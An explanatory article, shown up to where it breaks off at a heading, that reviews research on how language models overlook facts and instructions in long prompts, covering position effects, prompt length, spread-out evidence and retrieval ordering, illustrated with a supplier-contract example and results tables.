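# How language models neglect information in long prompts

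## What does it mean for a model to neglect part of its prompt?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The prompt is everything the model is given before it starts to write, and it can run from a single line to hundreds of pages. People who supply that much material tend to assume that the model will take account of all of it, and often it does. A model neglects a fact or instruction when it answers as if that fact or instruction were not in the prompt, even though anyone who scrolls up can see it. Neglect matters most to people who use a prompt to convey something the model could not otherwise have learned, such as the terms of a contract or a patient's allergy.

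### What a prompt contains

Models read and write in tokens. A token is often a whole word, though longer or rarer words take several. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Instructions, messages, documents, images, the results of tool calls, and the model's reply all count toward this limit. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* puts it at one million tokens for the company's current Claude models and 200,000 for some older ones. The page also warns that accuracy falls as the number of tokens grows, a problem popularly called "context rot".

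A long prompt usually has four parts: the system prompt, documents, the conversation so far, and the question, which tends to come near the end. The system prompt holds instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, often out of the user's sight. The user may paste in the documents, or the application may add them through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system picks passages from a larger collection that seem relevant to the question. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a file system or a mailbox, also adds the result of each step to its prompt. Some of the text is there before the user types anything. In documentation for its coding agent, Anthropic lists notes saved from earlier sessions (680 tokens in the illustration) and a description of the user's computer (280 tokens), in addition to the system prompt.

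Reasoning models write out extended working before they answer. This working sits in the context window between the documents and the answer, and it can make it harder for the model to find information in the documents. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave five small open models a long table of keys and values. The models found the right value far more often when the prompt named the key than when they first had to solve a maths problem to work out which key they needed, even though they kept getting the maths right.

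A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token it writes, the model compares its current state with all the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and blends in information from each according to that weight. All the text in the window stays accessible, but the weights share a fixed total, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token instruction would get half the total when the window held 500 other tokens, and a twentieth when it held 9,500. Trained models do not spread it evenly, and some parts of the mechanism seem to specialise in fetching earlier text. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which models with those parts switched off lost track of names and format rules. Dilution still has an effect in trained models. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem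 for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) ran small models on pairs of different prompts followed by identical text, and found that the difference between the two inside the model shrank steadily as the text went on.

### The three conditions

A model neglects a piece of information when three conditions hold. The information is in the prompt when the model answers. The task needs it, meaning that without it the right answer would be different or impossible to determine. The same model uses the information correctly when the prompt is short.

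A supermarket buyer, for example, has ordered yoghurt for delivery on 1 December. She pastes a 40-page supplier brief into a prompt and asks for the last day she can cancel free of charge. Page 3 gives the general rule of 30 days' notice, but a single clause on page 27, among paragraphs about pallets and invoices, sets the notice period for refrigerated goods at 90 days. The right answer is therefore 2 September. A model that neglects the clause will most likely answer 1 November, and if the buyer cancels in October, she will have to pay.

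All three conditions are easy to check here. A text search of what the application actually sent to the model confirms that the clause is there. Without the clause, the right answer would be 1 November, so the task needs it. If the model answers 2 September when given only the general rule, the clause, the order and the question, it can do the task.

Researchers make the same checks with scores over many questions. *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, tested models from 2023 on 2,655 queries that people had typed into Google. Each query came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which held the answer. The study also ran two baselines. With no passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training. With only the right passage, it answered 88.3% correctly. The right passage therefore raised its score by about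 32 points, and any score below 88.3% on a longer prompt was due to the other passages or the position of the right one.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, turns baselines like these into one fraction:

(score with the long prompt − score with no evidence) ÷ (score with the evidence alone − score with no evidence)

A value near 1 means the model gets nearly the full benefit of the evidence in the long prompt, and a value near 0 means it gets hardly any. Subtracting the score without evidence matters because two systems that both score 60% have gained very different amounts from the prompt if one would have scored 50% with no evidence and the other 10%. The fraction can be negative. When Liu and colleagues put the passage with the answer in an unfavorable position among 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than it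 had with no passages. If the evidence alone does not improve the score, the fraction is meaningless, and those questions cannot be used to detect neglect.

### What looks like neglect and is not

In the newspaper explainer *AI amnesia*, Kumari (2026) separates several problems that users tend to treat as one when a chatbot "forgets". Some of them have nothing to do with how a model uses its prompt and need different fixes.

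Text can be lost before the model answers. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, Anthropic offers developers a service that replaces the earlier parts with a summary, and a chat application may drop the oldest messages. Anthropic's coding agent loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its saved notes, whichever comes first, so a warning on line 300 doesn't reach the model at the start of a session. If the buyer's application had summarised the brief and left out page 27, the model would not have neglected that page, because it would never have received it. Lost text is harder to distinguish from neglected text in systems that store information across conversations. *MemTrace* (2026) tested 13 configurations of such systems on hard questions for which a simple search could reach the necessary evidence, and they still failed on between 69.2% and 88.2% of those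 questions. These failures include cases where the evidence never arrived in a usable form and cases where it arrived but was not used, so only some of them can count as neglect.

A model may also set an instruction aside because another one outranks it. Developers commonly train models to put the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above instructions inside documents, which an attacker might have planted. If the supplier brief contains the line "reply in Italian" and the system prompt requires English, an English answer is correct. It can be hard to tell this ranking from neglect. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave agents the same rule in the same working environment, once in the user's message and once in a document. The open model gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when it came from the user and in 64.9% when it came from the document, and all 12 models broke it more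 often in the document condition. The violation rate alone does not show whether the agents overlooked the document's rule or read it and gave it less authority.

A model may also fail because it can't do the task. If it gets the date wrong even from a four-line prompt, it has a problem with calendar arithmetic, and a shorter prompt will not help. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for texts of 100 sections. GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two, though both models are now old. The result looks like a disregarded instruction, but the prompt was simple, and earlier research that He and colleagues cite attributes such shortfalls to a lack of long examples in training.

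### Four ways to fail

Sometimes the model does not find the item. Liu and colleagues built a test of only this ability. The prompt holds up to 300 pairs of random character strings, and the model is given one string and has to return its partner. Several of the 2023 models often failed when the pair was in the middle of the list. In the buyer's case, a reasoning model that failed this way would never mention 90 days in its written reasoning.

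A model can also find the item and then not use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46, and it asks for x3. The model answered 146. When Du and colleagues inserted 25,000 blank spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it said that it had no value for x2 and could not solve the problem. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents with growing contexts similarly retrieved the right figures and then wrote down distorted ones. In the buyer's case, the model would quote the 90-day clause in its working but still count back 30 days.

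A model can answer from patterns it learned in training instead of from the information in its prompt. For example, a model trained on thousands of contracts may give the notice period as thirty days, which is common, even if page 27 of the contract specifies a different period. This kind of neglect is hard to notice because the common answer is usually right. The error appears only when the fact in the prompt is unusual, and people often write long briefs because they need to include unusual facts.

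Finally, a model may follow an instruction at first and drop it later in the output. Suppose the buyer asks for a summary of the terms and a calendar of deadlines. The summary gives 90 days for refrigerated goods, but the calendar, three pages later, lists the yoghurt deadline as 1 November. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) offers one possible explanation, that as the output grows, a model relies more on its own recent text and less on the original instructions.

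The same thing can happen over several rounds of conversation. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models revise research proposals under fixed constraints while a simulated user kept asking for more novelty or another component. When asked, the models could restate the constraints almost perfectly, but human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals they checked from these conversations, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn. The user's pressure contributed to this result, so neglect doesn't explain all of it. The result does show that asking a model to restate a rule is not enough to check whether the model is following it.

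### Move it, add to it, remove it

Most of the evidence on neglect comes from three simple experiments, and the buyer could run all of them on her brief.

She can move the clause from page 27 to page 1, then to page 20, then to just before her question, leaving every other word unchanged. If the model answers 2 September when the clause is on page 1 and 1 November when it is on page 20, she has found a position effect, a change in performance caused only by moving the relevant information. The position gap is the difference in performance between the best and worst positions. Liu and colleagues obtained their U-shaped curve this way, with the best scores at the two ends of the prompt, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same set-up to newer models. The clause has to make sense in every position. If it reads "for these goods the period is 90 days" and depends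 on a heading above it, moving it changes its meaning and invalidates the experiment.

She can start with a two-page version of the brief that the model handles correctly, then put the other pages back around the clause a few at a time. If the answer goes wrong while the clause, the order and the question stay the same, that is a length effect. What she adds also matters. Pages on the supplier's history only add length, whereas a paragraph that requires 60 days' notice for price changes is a distractor, which is text that resembles the relevant information but does not answer the question. An answer of 2 October means that the model probably counted back 60 days and used the wrong clause, while 1 November suggests that it applied the general rule. Added pages can also shift the clause towards the middle of the prompt, so a careful test keeps its relative position fixed.

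She can also run a removal test, which compares the model's answers to the same prompt with and without one piece of information. Here she removes the clause, which makes 1 November the right answer. If the model gives 1 November both times, the clause had no visible effect on the answer and the model neglected it. If it gives 2 September with the clause and 1 November without it, the clause affected the answer. An odder result, 2 September both times, would suggest that the 90-day period also appears somewhere else in the brief.

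Deleting information from a prompt can reveal correct answers that do not come from the prompt. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) took 53 puzzles from a linguistics olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They deleted one example from each puzzle, where possible one containing a word that the questions required and that appeared nowhere else. They told three models to answer "N/A" whenever the information was insufficient, but the models rarely did. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as well on a version with an example missing as on the original, even though the same model, acting as a judge, had declared that version unsolvable. It may have seen the published puzzles in training, or it may have guessed the missing words from related forms. The paper does not establish which, but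 in either case a good score on the original puzzle is weak evidence that the model was using the examples.

Asking the model which parts of the prompt it relied on would be quicker, but its answers can be wrong. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted prompt words one at a time, measured how much each deletion changed the likelihood of the model's response, and asked the model whether the response depended on that word. The models said that between 9.1% and 68.0% of the words with a substantial measured influence made no difference, depending on the model and the set of questions.

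Many of the influential words were trivial. This matters for the buyer too, because deleting almost anything can change the wording of an answer, so she should check whether the date changes. Comparing one run before the deletion with one run after it proves little, since the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

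## Does it matter where in the prompt a fact stands?

A fact's position in the prompt can matter a great deal. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on one test fell 22 points when the passage it needed moved from the top of the prompt to the middle. More recent models usually lose less than five points in tests of the same design, but those tests were also easier. The loss also depends on how full the context window is, whether the model needs one fact or several, and what the rest of the text looks like.

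### The U-shaped curve

Most research on position starts from the Wikipedia test by Liu and colleagues, in which only one passage in a set contains the answer to a question. The others are hard to dismiss because a search system picked the passages most relevant to the question that did not contain the answer. For example, the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics" came with a passage about Maria Goeppert Mayer, who won the prize some 60 years later.

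Liu and colleagues moved the passage containing the answer to different places in the prompt and kept the other passages in order of relevance. They tested two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B, and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-1.3. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with 20 passages in the prompt, roughly 3,000 tokens. The outer columns give each model's scores with no passages and with only the passage containing the answer.

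| Model | No passages | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the U-shaped curve most clearly. It did best when the relevant passage came first. When the passage was in the middle, the model did about as well as it had with no passages at all, and when the passage came last, it did a little better than that. People similarly remember the first and last items of a list best, which psychologists call the serial-position effect.

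The other models behaved differently. LongChat-13B was most accurate when the fact was at the start of the prompt and hardly recovered when it was at the end. MPT-30B-Instruct was most accurate when the fact was at the end, and Claude-1.3's accuracy barely changed with position. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 22.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16.1 for LongChat-13B, 4.5 for MPT-30B-Instruct and 4.2 for Claude-1.3.

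A small position gap does not mean that a model uses its prompt well, since a model that neglected every passage equally would have a gap of zero. Claude-1.3 answered 76.1% of the questions when given only the right passage, but at most 60.1% when the prompt also contained 19 others. The fraction from the previous section, which measures how much of the evidence's benefit remains in the long prompt, is 0.42 for Claude-1.3 in its best position and 0.27 in its worst. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it is 0.61 when the right passage comes first and slightly below zero when it is in the middle.

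Liu and colleagues also checked whether the design of their test had produced the U-shaped curve. The models might have learned that search results come in order of relevance and so trusted the top one. To test this, the researchers shuffled the wrong passages and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly at the very top and rose slightly elsewhere, but the curve kept its U shape. The wrong passages might also have been too distracting. When the researchers used random Wikipedia passages instead, every model did better, but accuracy was still lower in the middle. A larger context window made almost no difference, since the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window had nearly the same curve as the 4,000-token version. GPT-4, which the researchers could afford to test on only 500 questions, scored higher throughout but still dipped in the middle.

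Model size did change which positions worked best. The smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), used facts best when they were at the end of the prompt. The versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters used facts best when they were at either the beginning or the end.

### Asking the question twice

In one test, a model looks up the partner of a random character string in a list of pairs, a task with almost none of the difficulties of ordinary language. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect with lists of 75, 140 and 300 pairs. The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 45.6% right with 300 pairs when the requested pair was at the worst position for that model, whereas a text search would make no errors.

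These models process text from left to right, so when the question comes last, they process the whole list before reaching the string they have to look up. Liu and colleagues therefore put the question before and after the list. Every model's accuracy became nearly perfect, and the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo got every 300-pair prompt right.

The same change did little for the Wikipedia questions. Accuracy rose slightly when the right passage stood at the very top and fell slightly elsewhere. This is probably because the model can look for an exact string by simple matching, whereas a question about Nobel prizes matches many passages in the stack, and the model still has to judge which one answers it.

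### Newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the design with 20 documents and the same five positions. It tests eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the position gaps in percentage points, with the models' reasoning modes switched off.

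| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of these models still do better at the two ends than in the middle, but the curves are shallow. The paper concludes that larger models have less position bias. The smallest model fits that pattern, with the widest gaps in every language, but the pattern is less clear in the rest of the table. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, yet both have an average gap of 4.1 points over the four languages.

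The gap also varies by language. Across all eight models, it averages 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. Both DeepSeek models have a gap in Arabic more than twice as large as in English, while GPT-5.2 has its smallest gap in Arabic. A model's gap in Arabic can therefore be larger or smaller than its English results suggest.

Differences of a point or two in this table mean very little. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is about ten questions out of 500. Each gap is also the difference between the highest and lowest of five scores, so even a model unaffected by position would usually show some gap by chance.

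The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 gave flatter curves when they wrote out extended working first, and it describes reasoning models as nearly immune to position bias. This is a strong claim to base on two models from one company, both of which already had small gaps in English. Experiments by Whitecross and Rahimi give another reason for caution, because in them a model's own working made a later lookup less reliable.

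The paper's error analysis gives some idea of how reasoning might help. The researchers looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38.4% of them, the model without reasoning had failed to resolve conflicts between documents. In another 27.7%, it had cited documents but left out the most relevant one. The researchers could not explain the remaining third.

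The same paper also tested multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option from A to B, C and D. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, even with a prompt to think step by step. A model whose results barely change with a fact's position among 20 documents can therefore still be affected by the order of four short options.

### How much of the improvement is real?

The English position gap is 22.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Differences between the two tests make it unsafe to compare these figures and conclude that the problem has shrunk by a factor of ten.

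*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* filled the prompt with documents drawn at random from the same dataset, so a question about physics might appear with documents on football and railways. In many such prompts, a model can find the right document just by matching words from the question. Liu and colleagues instead chose passages that share words with the question. The 2026 paper also used different questions and scored the answers more strictly.

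Stored knowledge is another problem, because a model that learned the answer in training can give it wherever the document stands, and its curve will be flat even if it never uses the document. Liu and colleagues measured this with their no-passage baseline, but the 2026 paper gives no such scores. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 92.2% of the questions from a trivia dataset without any passages. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, it answered 49.6% correctly, and the three smaller models answered between 20% and 31%. Those smaller models were also more sensitive to position on PopQA than on the other datasets. Larger models may therefore have flatter curves partly because they need the documents less.

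Some of the improvement is probably real. When Liu and colleagues used random passages, the 2023 models still did worse on facts in the middle of the prompt, so easier distractors cannot explain all of it. The apparent size of the improvement depends on which older model is used for comparison. Claude-1.3 had a gap of only 4.2 points, even with the harder passages, so the gap shrinks by about two points from Claude-1.3 to GPT-5.2, rather than twenty. A fair test would give current models the original passages and include a baseline for what they already know.

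### When the prompt nearly fills the window

Twenty passages take up very little of a modern context window. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the strength and shape of the effect vary with the model, task and prompt length. Some studies of very long prompts found no dip in the middle.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and measured the length of each prompt as a share of the model's window, from 6% to 100%. Each prompt contained a short passage with a few linked facts, for example that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, at the start, in the middle or at the end of unrelated text.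 They asked one question that the passage answers directly (is Julie younger than Julian?) and one that takes a step of reasoning (is Samantha younger than Julian?).

They measured the depth of the dip as:

(accuracy at the start − accuracy in the middle) + (accuracy at the end − accuracy in the middle)

The dip counts as zero unless accuracy is higher at both ends than in the middle. On average, it was deepest when the prompt filled about 38% of the context window for direct questions and about 25% for reasoning questions. It shrank sharply once the prompt filled more than half the window, because accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, not because the middle improved. Accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions when the facts came last, worse when they came in the middle and worst when they came first.

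The buyer's 40-page brief might come to 25,000 tokens. That is 2.5% of a million-token window, less than the smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested. The same brief fills more than three quarters of a 32,000-token window, and their results suggest that the model would be at least as likely to miss a clause on page 1 as one on page 20.

The pattern also appeared in a more realistic test, where one Wikipedia page among many held the answer. The researchers had picked questions that three of the models could not answer without that page. But the pattern does not fit all the older evidence. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, 20 passages filled about 70% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's smaller window and less than a fifth of its larger one, yet both versions did far better with the answer passage at the top than anywhere else. The cause may be something related to the share of the window filled,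 such as the length of the texts a model saw in training, which Veseli and colleagues themselves suggest as a possible cause.

Their paired questions also suggest that moving a fact into a bad position mostly stops the model from finding it, and does less to stop the model from reasoning with it afterwards. When a model got the direct question right, it answered between 72% and 82% of the matching reasoning questions correctly, depending on the model. When it got the direct question wrong, the figure was between 35% and 52%, about what guessing would give on questions with two possible answers. For some models, position hardly affected reasoning when they had answered the direct question correctly.

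### Several facts, spread apart

In all the tests so far, the answer is in one place. Many real questions need several pieces of information, and the distance between the pieces can matter more than their position in the prompt. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, using 32,000-token prompts that each contained ten relevant items. In one task, the model gets a long table of people and has to list everyone from a given country.

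The researchers first kept the ten rows together and moved them as a block through 16 positions, from the start of the table to the end. GPT-4o mini found at least 96% of the rows wherever the block stood, and Qwen 2.5 72B found at least 92.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 dropped to 45% at its worst position.

The researchers then spread the rows out. GPT-4o mini found all of the rows when they were side by side, 84.5% when there was a little space between them, and 80% when they were spread evenly over the whole table. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 100% to 81% with the first small separation, and to as low as 63.5% with wider ones. Qwen 2.5 14B, which had done much better than the 7-billion-parameter version when the rows moved together as a block, fell from 99.5% to 59%.

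Most of the loss came with the smallest separation between the ten rows. The paper's spacing formula widens the nine gaps between the rows of a 32,000-token prompt in 15 steps, from about 240 tokens each to roughly 3,600. After the initial drop, the scores mostly rose and fell instead of declining steadily, as they should have if distance itself were the problem. It may matter more that the rows no longer form a block. A model that finds one row of a block can carry on copying the next ones, but with scattered rows it has to start a new search each time and decide when it is finished. Tian and colleagues say that they cannot explain the effect. The task also has only 15 to 20 hand-made examples, so small differences between neighbouring scores are not reliable.

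GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 14B also did much worse when the question came only after the table than when it came before the table or in both places. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for random strings, another lookup task.

The buyer's question about a single cancellation date is easier to answer than a request for every deadline in the brief. For the full list, the model has to collect clauses from many pages, and an answer with eight of the ten deadlines looks as complete as one with all ten.

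### Position in a retrieval system

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which passage was the right one. A retrieval system can only rank passages by how relevant they seem. If the model favours the two ends of the prompt, placing the highest-ranked passages there should help.

Cuconasu and colleagues tested this idea and found that it hardly helps. They began by measuring how misleading each wrong passage was. They showed a model the question with that one passage and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The probability that the model answered anyway is the passage's distracting effect:

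distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

A passage that scores above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor, and one below 0.2 as a weak one.

In a controlled test with five passages, four of them weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with the right passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last, a shallow version of the familiar U-shaped pattern. The researchers then moved a hard distractor through a set of weak ones, with no right passage in the prompt. The pattern was again U-shaped, as the model was most likely to give an answer, which had to be wrong, when the hard distractor was first or last. The positions that make a good passage more useful therefore also make a misleading one more harmful.

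Real search results contain both relevant passages and hard distractors. With the two better search methods in the study, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. Better search methods found more of the right passages but also more misleading ones, and both tended to rank near the top. A system that moves its top-ranked passages into the favoured positions is therefore likely to move hard distractors there too.

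Cuconasu and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the top five passages. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.7% when the order matched the model's preferred positions and 71.0% when the order was random. Across four models, four search methods and prompts of five or ten passages, only one ordering beat random shuffling by a statistically significant margin, scoring 71.0% against 68.9% for random shuffling.

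The researchers report significance tests only against random order, and their tables show signs of a small effect that these tests would not detect. With the best search method, scores were higher in seven of eight comparisons when the top-ranked passage was next to the question than when it was furthest away. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Qwen 2.5 7B, and several were well under one point.

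These results come from short prompts and simple factual questions, so they are weak evidence about how models handle a 40-page brief or a prompt that nearly fills the window. In these tests, the quality of the other passages mattered more than the order. Moving the right passage among weak distractors changed Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by less than four points. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about six points when the hard one was in the middle and by more than seven when it was next to the question.

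## Does a longer prompt hurt even when the fact is easy to find?

Often it does. In several experiments, models gave worse answers after researchers added thousands of tokens of irrelevant text, even when the models could still repeat the relevant facts word for word. The loss ranges from nothing to most of a model's score, depending on the model and the task. Some of the largest losses came from artificial filler, such as long runs of blank spaces, which seems to cause problems beyond those caused by length. Text that resembles the needed fact usually lowers scores more than unrelated text of the same length.

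### Changing only the length

Long prompts tend to come with harder tasks and more distractors, so comparing them with short prompts does not show the effect of length alone. *CL-bench* (2026), for example, tests whether models can learn new material from a prompt. Every model did worse with longer material, but longer material also contains more to learn.

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, made an early attempt to vary prompt length alone. They wrote true-or-false questions that each depended on two invented facts, which no model could know from training. They then padded the prompt from about 250 tokens to 3,000 without changing the two paragraphs that contained the facts. The average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing.

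For most models, padding the prompt with passages from unrelated books lowered accuracy more than padding it with paragraphs from other questions of the same kind. Levy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought unrelated text would be easier to ignore. Accuracy fell even when the padding was only more copies of the two needed paragraphs, which left nothing to search for and no irrelevant text to distract the model, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less affected by this kind of padding.

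The models' errors also changed with prompt length. In longer prompts, the models more often answered that the text did not contain enough information, and some increasingly favoured the answer "false". When told to reason step by step, most copied out fewer of the needed facts as the prompts grew. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore have come from failing to find the facts, and a different experimental design was needed to rule that out.

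### Perfect recall and wrong answers

Du and colleagues, who found that a model lost the value of x2 after 25,000 blank spaces, tested five models on four tasks: school maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions, short programming exercises, and sums of three variables from a list of 50. They put each problem's evidence at the start of the prompt and its question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between.

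In separate runs, the researchers asked two open models to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays by the programmer Paul Graham as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, the same share as without filler. But its accuracy in answering those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

The table shows how many percentage points the two open models lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler. "Hidden filler" means the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler but kept the evidence and the question as far apart as before. In the last column, the blank spaces come first and the evidence is right before the question. The scores without filler come from the essay experiment, and the no-filler scores in the other experiments differ from them by up to about six points.

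| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays | Blank spaces | Hidden filler | Blank spaces first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, maths | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, programming | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
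| Mistral, maths | 70.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Where copying stayed near perfect, the model could clearly find the evidence, but the essays might still have distracted it. Replacing them with blank spaces, which carry no meaning that could distract, shrank every loss but eliminated none. Hiding the filler so that the model cannot attend to it rules out distraction altogether. That leaves the distance between the evidence and the question, so Du and colleagues also put the two side by side. This cut Llama's loss on the sums from 48 points to 20, so distance matters there, but its loss on multiple-choice questions barely changed.

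The paper's summary gives the losses as 13.9% to 85%. Both figures match percentage-point drops for the open models with essay filler, but the range leaves out some smaller losses, such as Llama's 5.4-point drop on the maths problems with 7,500 tokens of essays. Retrieval wasn't perfect throughout either, as Llama's copying score on the sums had fallen by 17 points at 30,000 tokens. The result at 7,500 tokens is more convincing, because accuracy had already dropped by 59 points and copying by only 8. Even then, a model that can copy the evidence on request may fail to look it up when solving the problem.

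The other three models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a version of Claude Sonnet. Du and colleagues tested these with blank spaces but did not check whether they could copy the input, because they sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The evidence for perfect retrieval therefore comes from two small open models. The commercial models mostly lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini got every sum right at every length. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7 on the maths, while Gemini gained 6 points on the maths. The exception was Claude, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on multiple choice. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form. Claude's published results for the sums and the programming exercises also match to the decimal, which suggests a mistake in one of them.

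The study also tested a remedy in which the model first copies the relevant text from the long prompt, then gets a new prompt containing only that text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's maths score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it had reached without filler. Evidently, the model could extract the text it needed for many of these problems and solve them once the essays were removed. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long sets of documents, but nothing on one set at 128,000 tokens. The method depends on the copying step, so if the buyer's model failed to copy the clause on page 27, the second prompt would not contain it.

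### Are blank spaces and hidden text neutral?

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that these experiments measure the effect of length. Liu placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and asked small open models for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters still got 96% to 99% right. When Liu hid the same filler from the model, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

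If filler hurts by distracting the model, hiding it should help. Liu's explanation is that hidden filler leaves a long gap in the position numbering, which models never encounter in training. Another of the small models, OLMo 2 1B, did lose some accuracy with visible filler, scoring 91% at only 2,048 tokens.

Blank spaces, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, have a similar problem. On multiple-choice questions, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% when visible neutral text extended the prompt to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when blank spaces extended it to the same length.

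These results show that a model can look up a single fact in a long prompt with almost no loss of accuracy. They show less about reasoning, because the multiple-choice test with neutral text stopped at 4,096 tokens. Yinuo Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. The objection also doesn't apply to two older results. Du and colleagues used essays, which were ordinary visible text and caused the largest losses, though distraction may explain part of that. Levy and colleagues used repeated paragraphs, which were also visible and contained no irrelevant information.

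### The Chroma report

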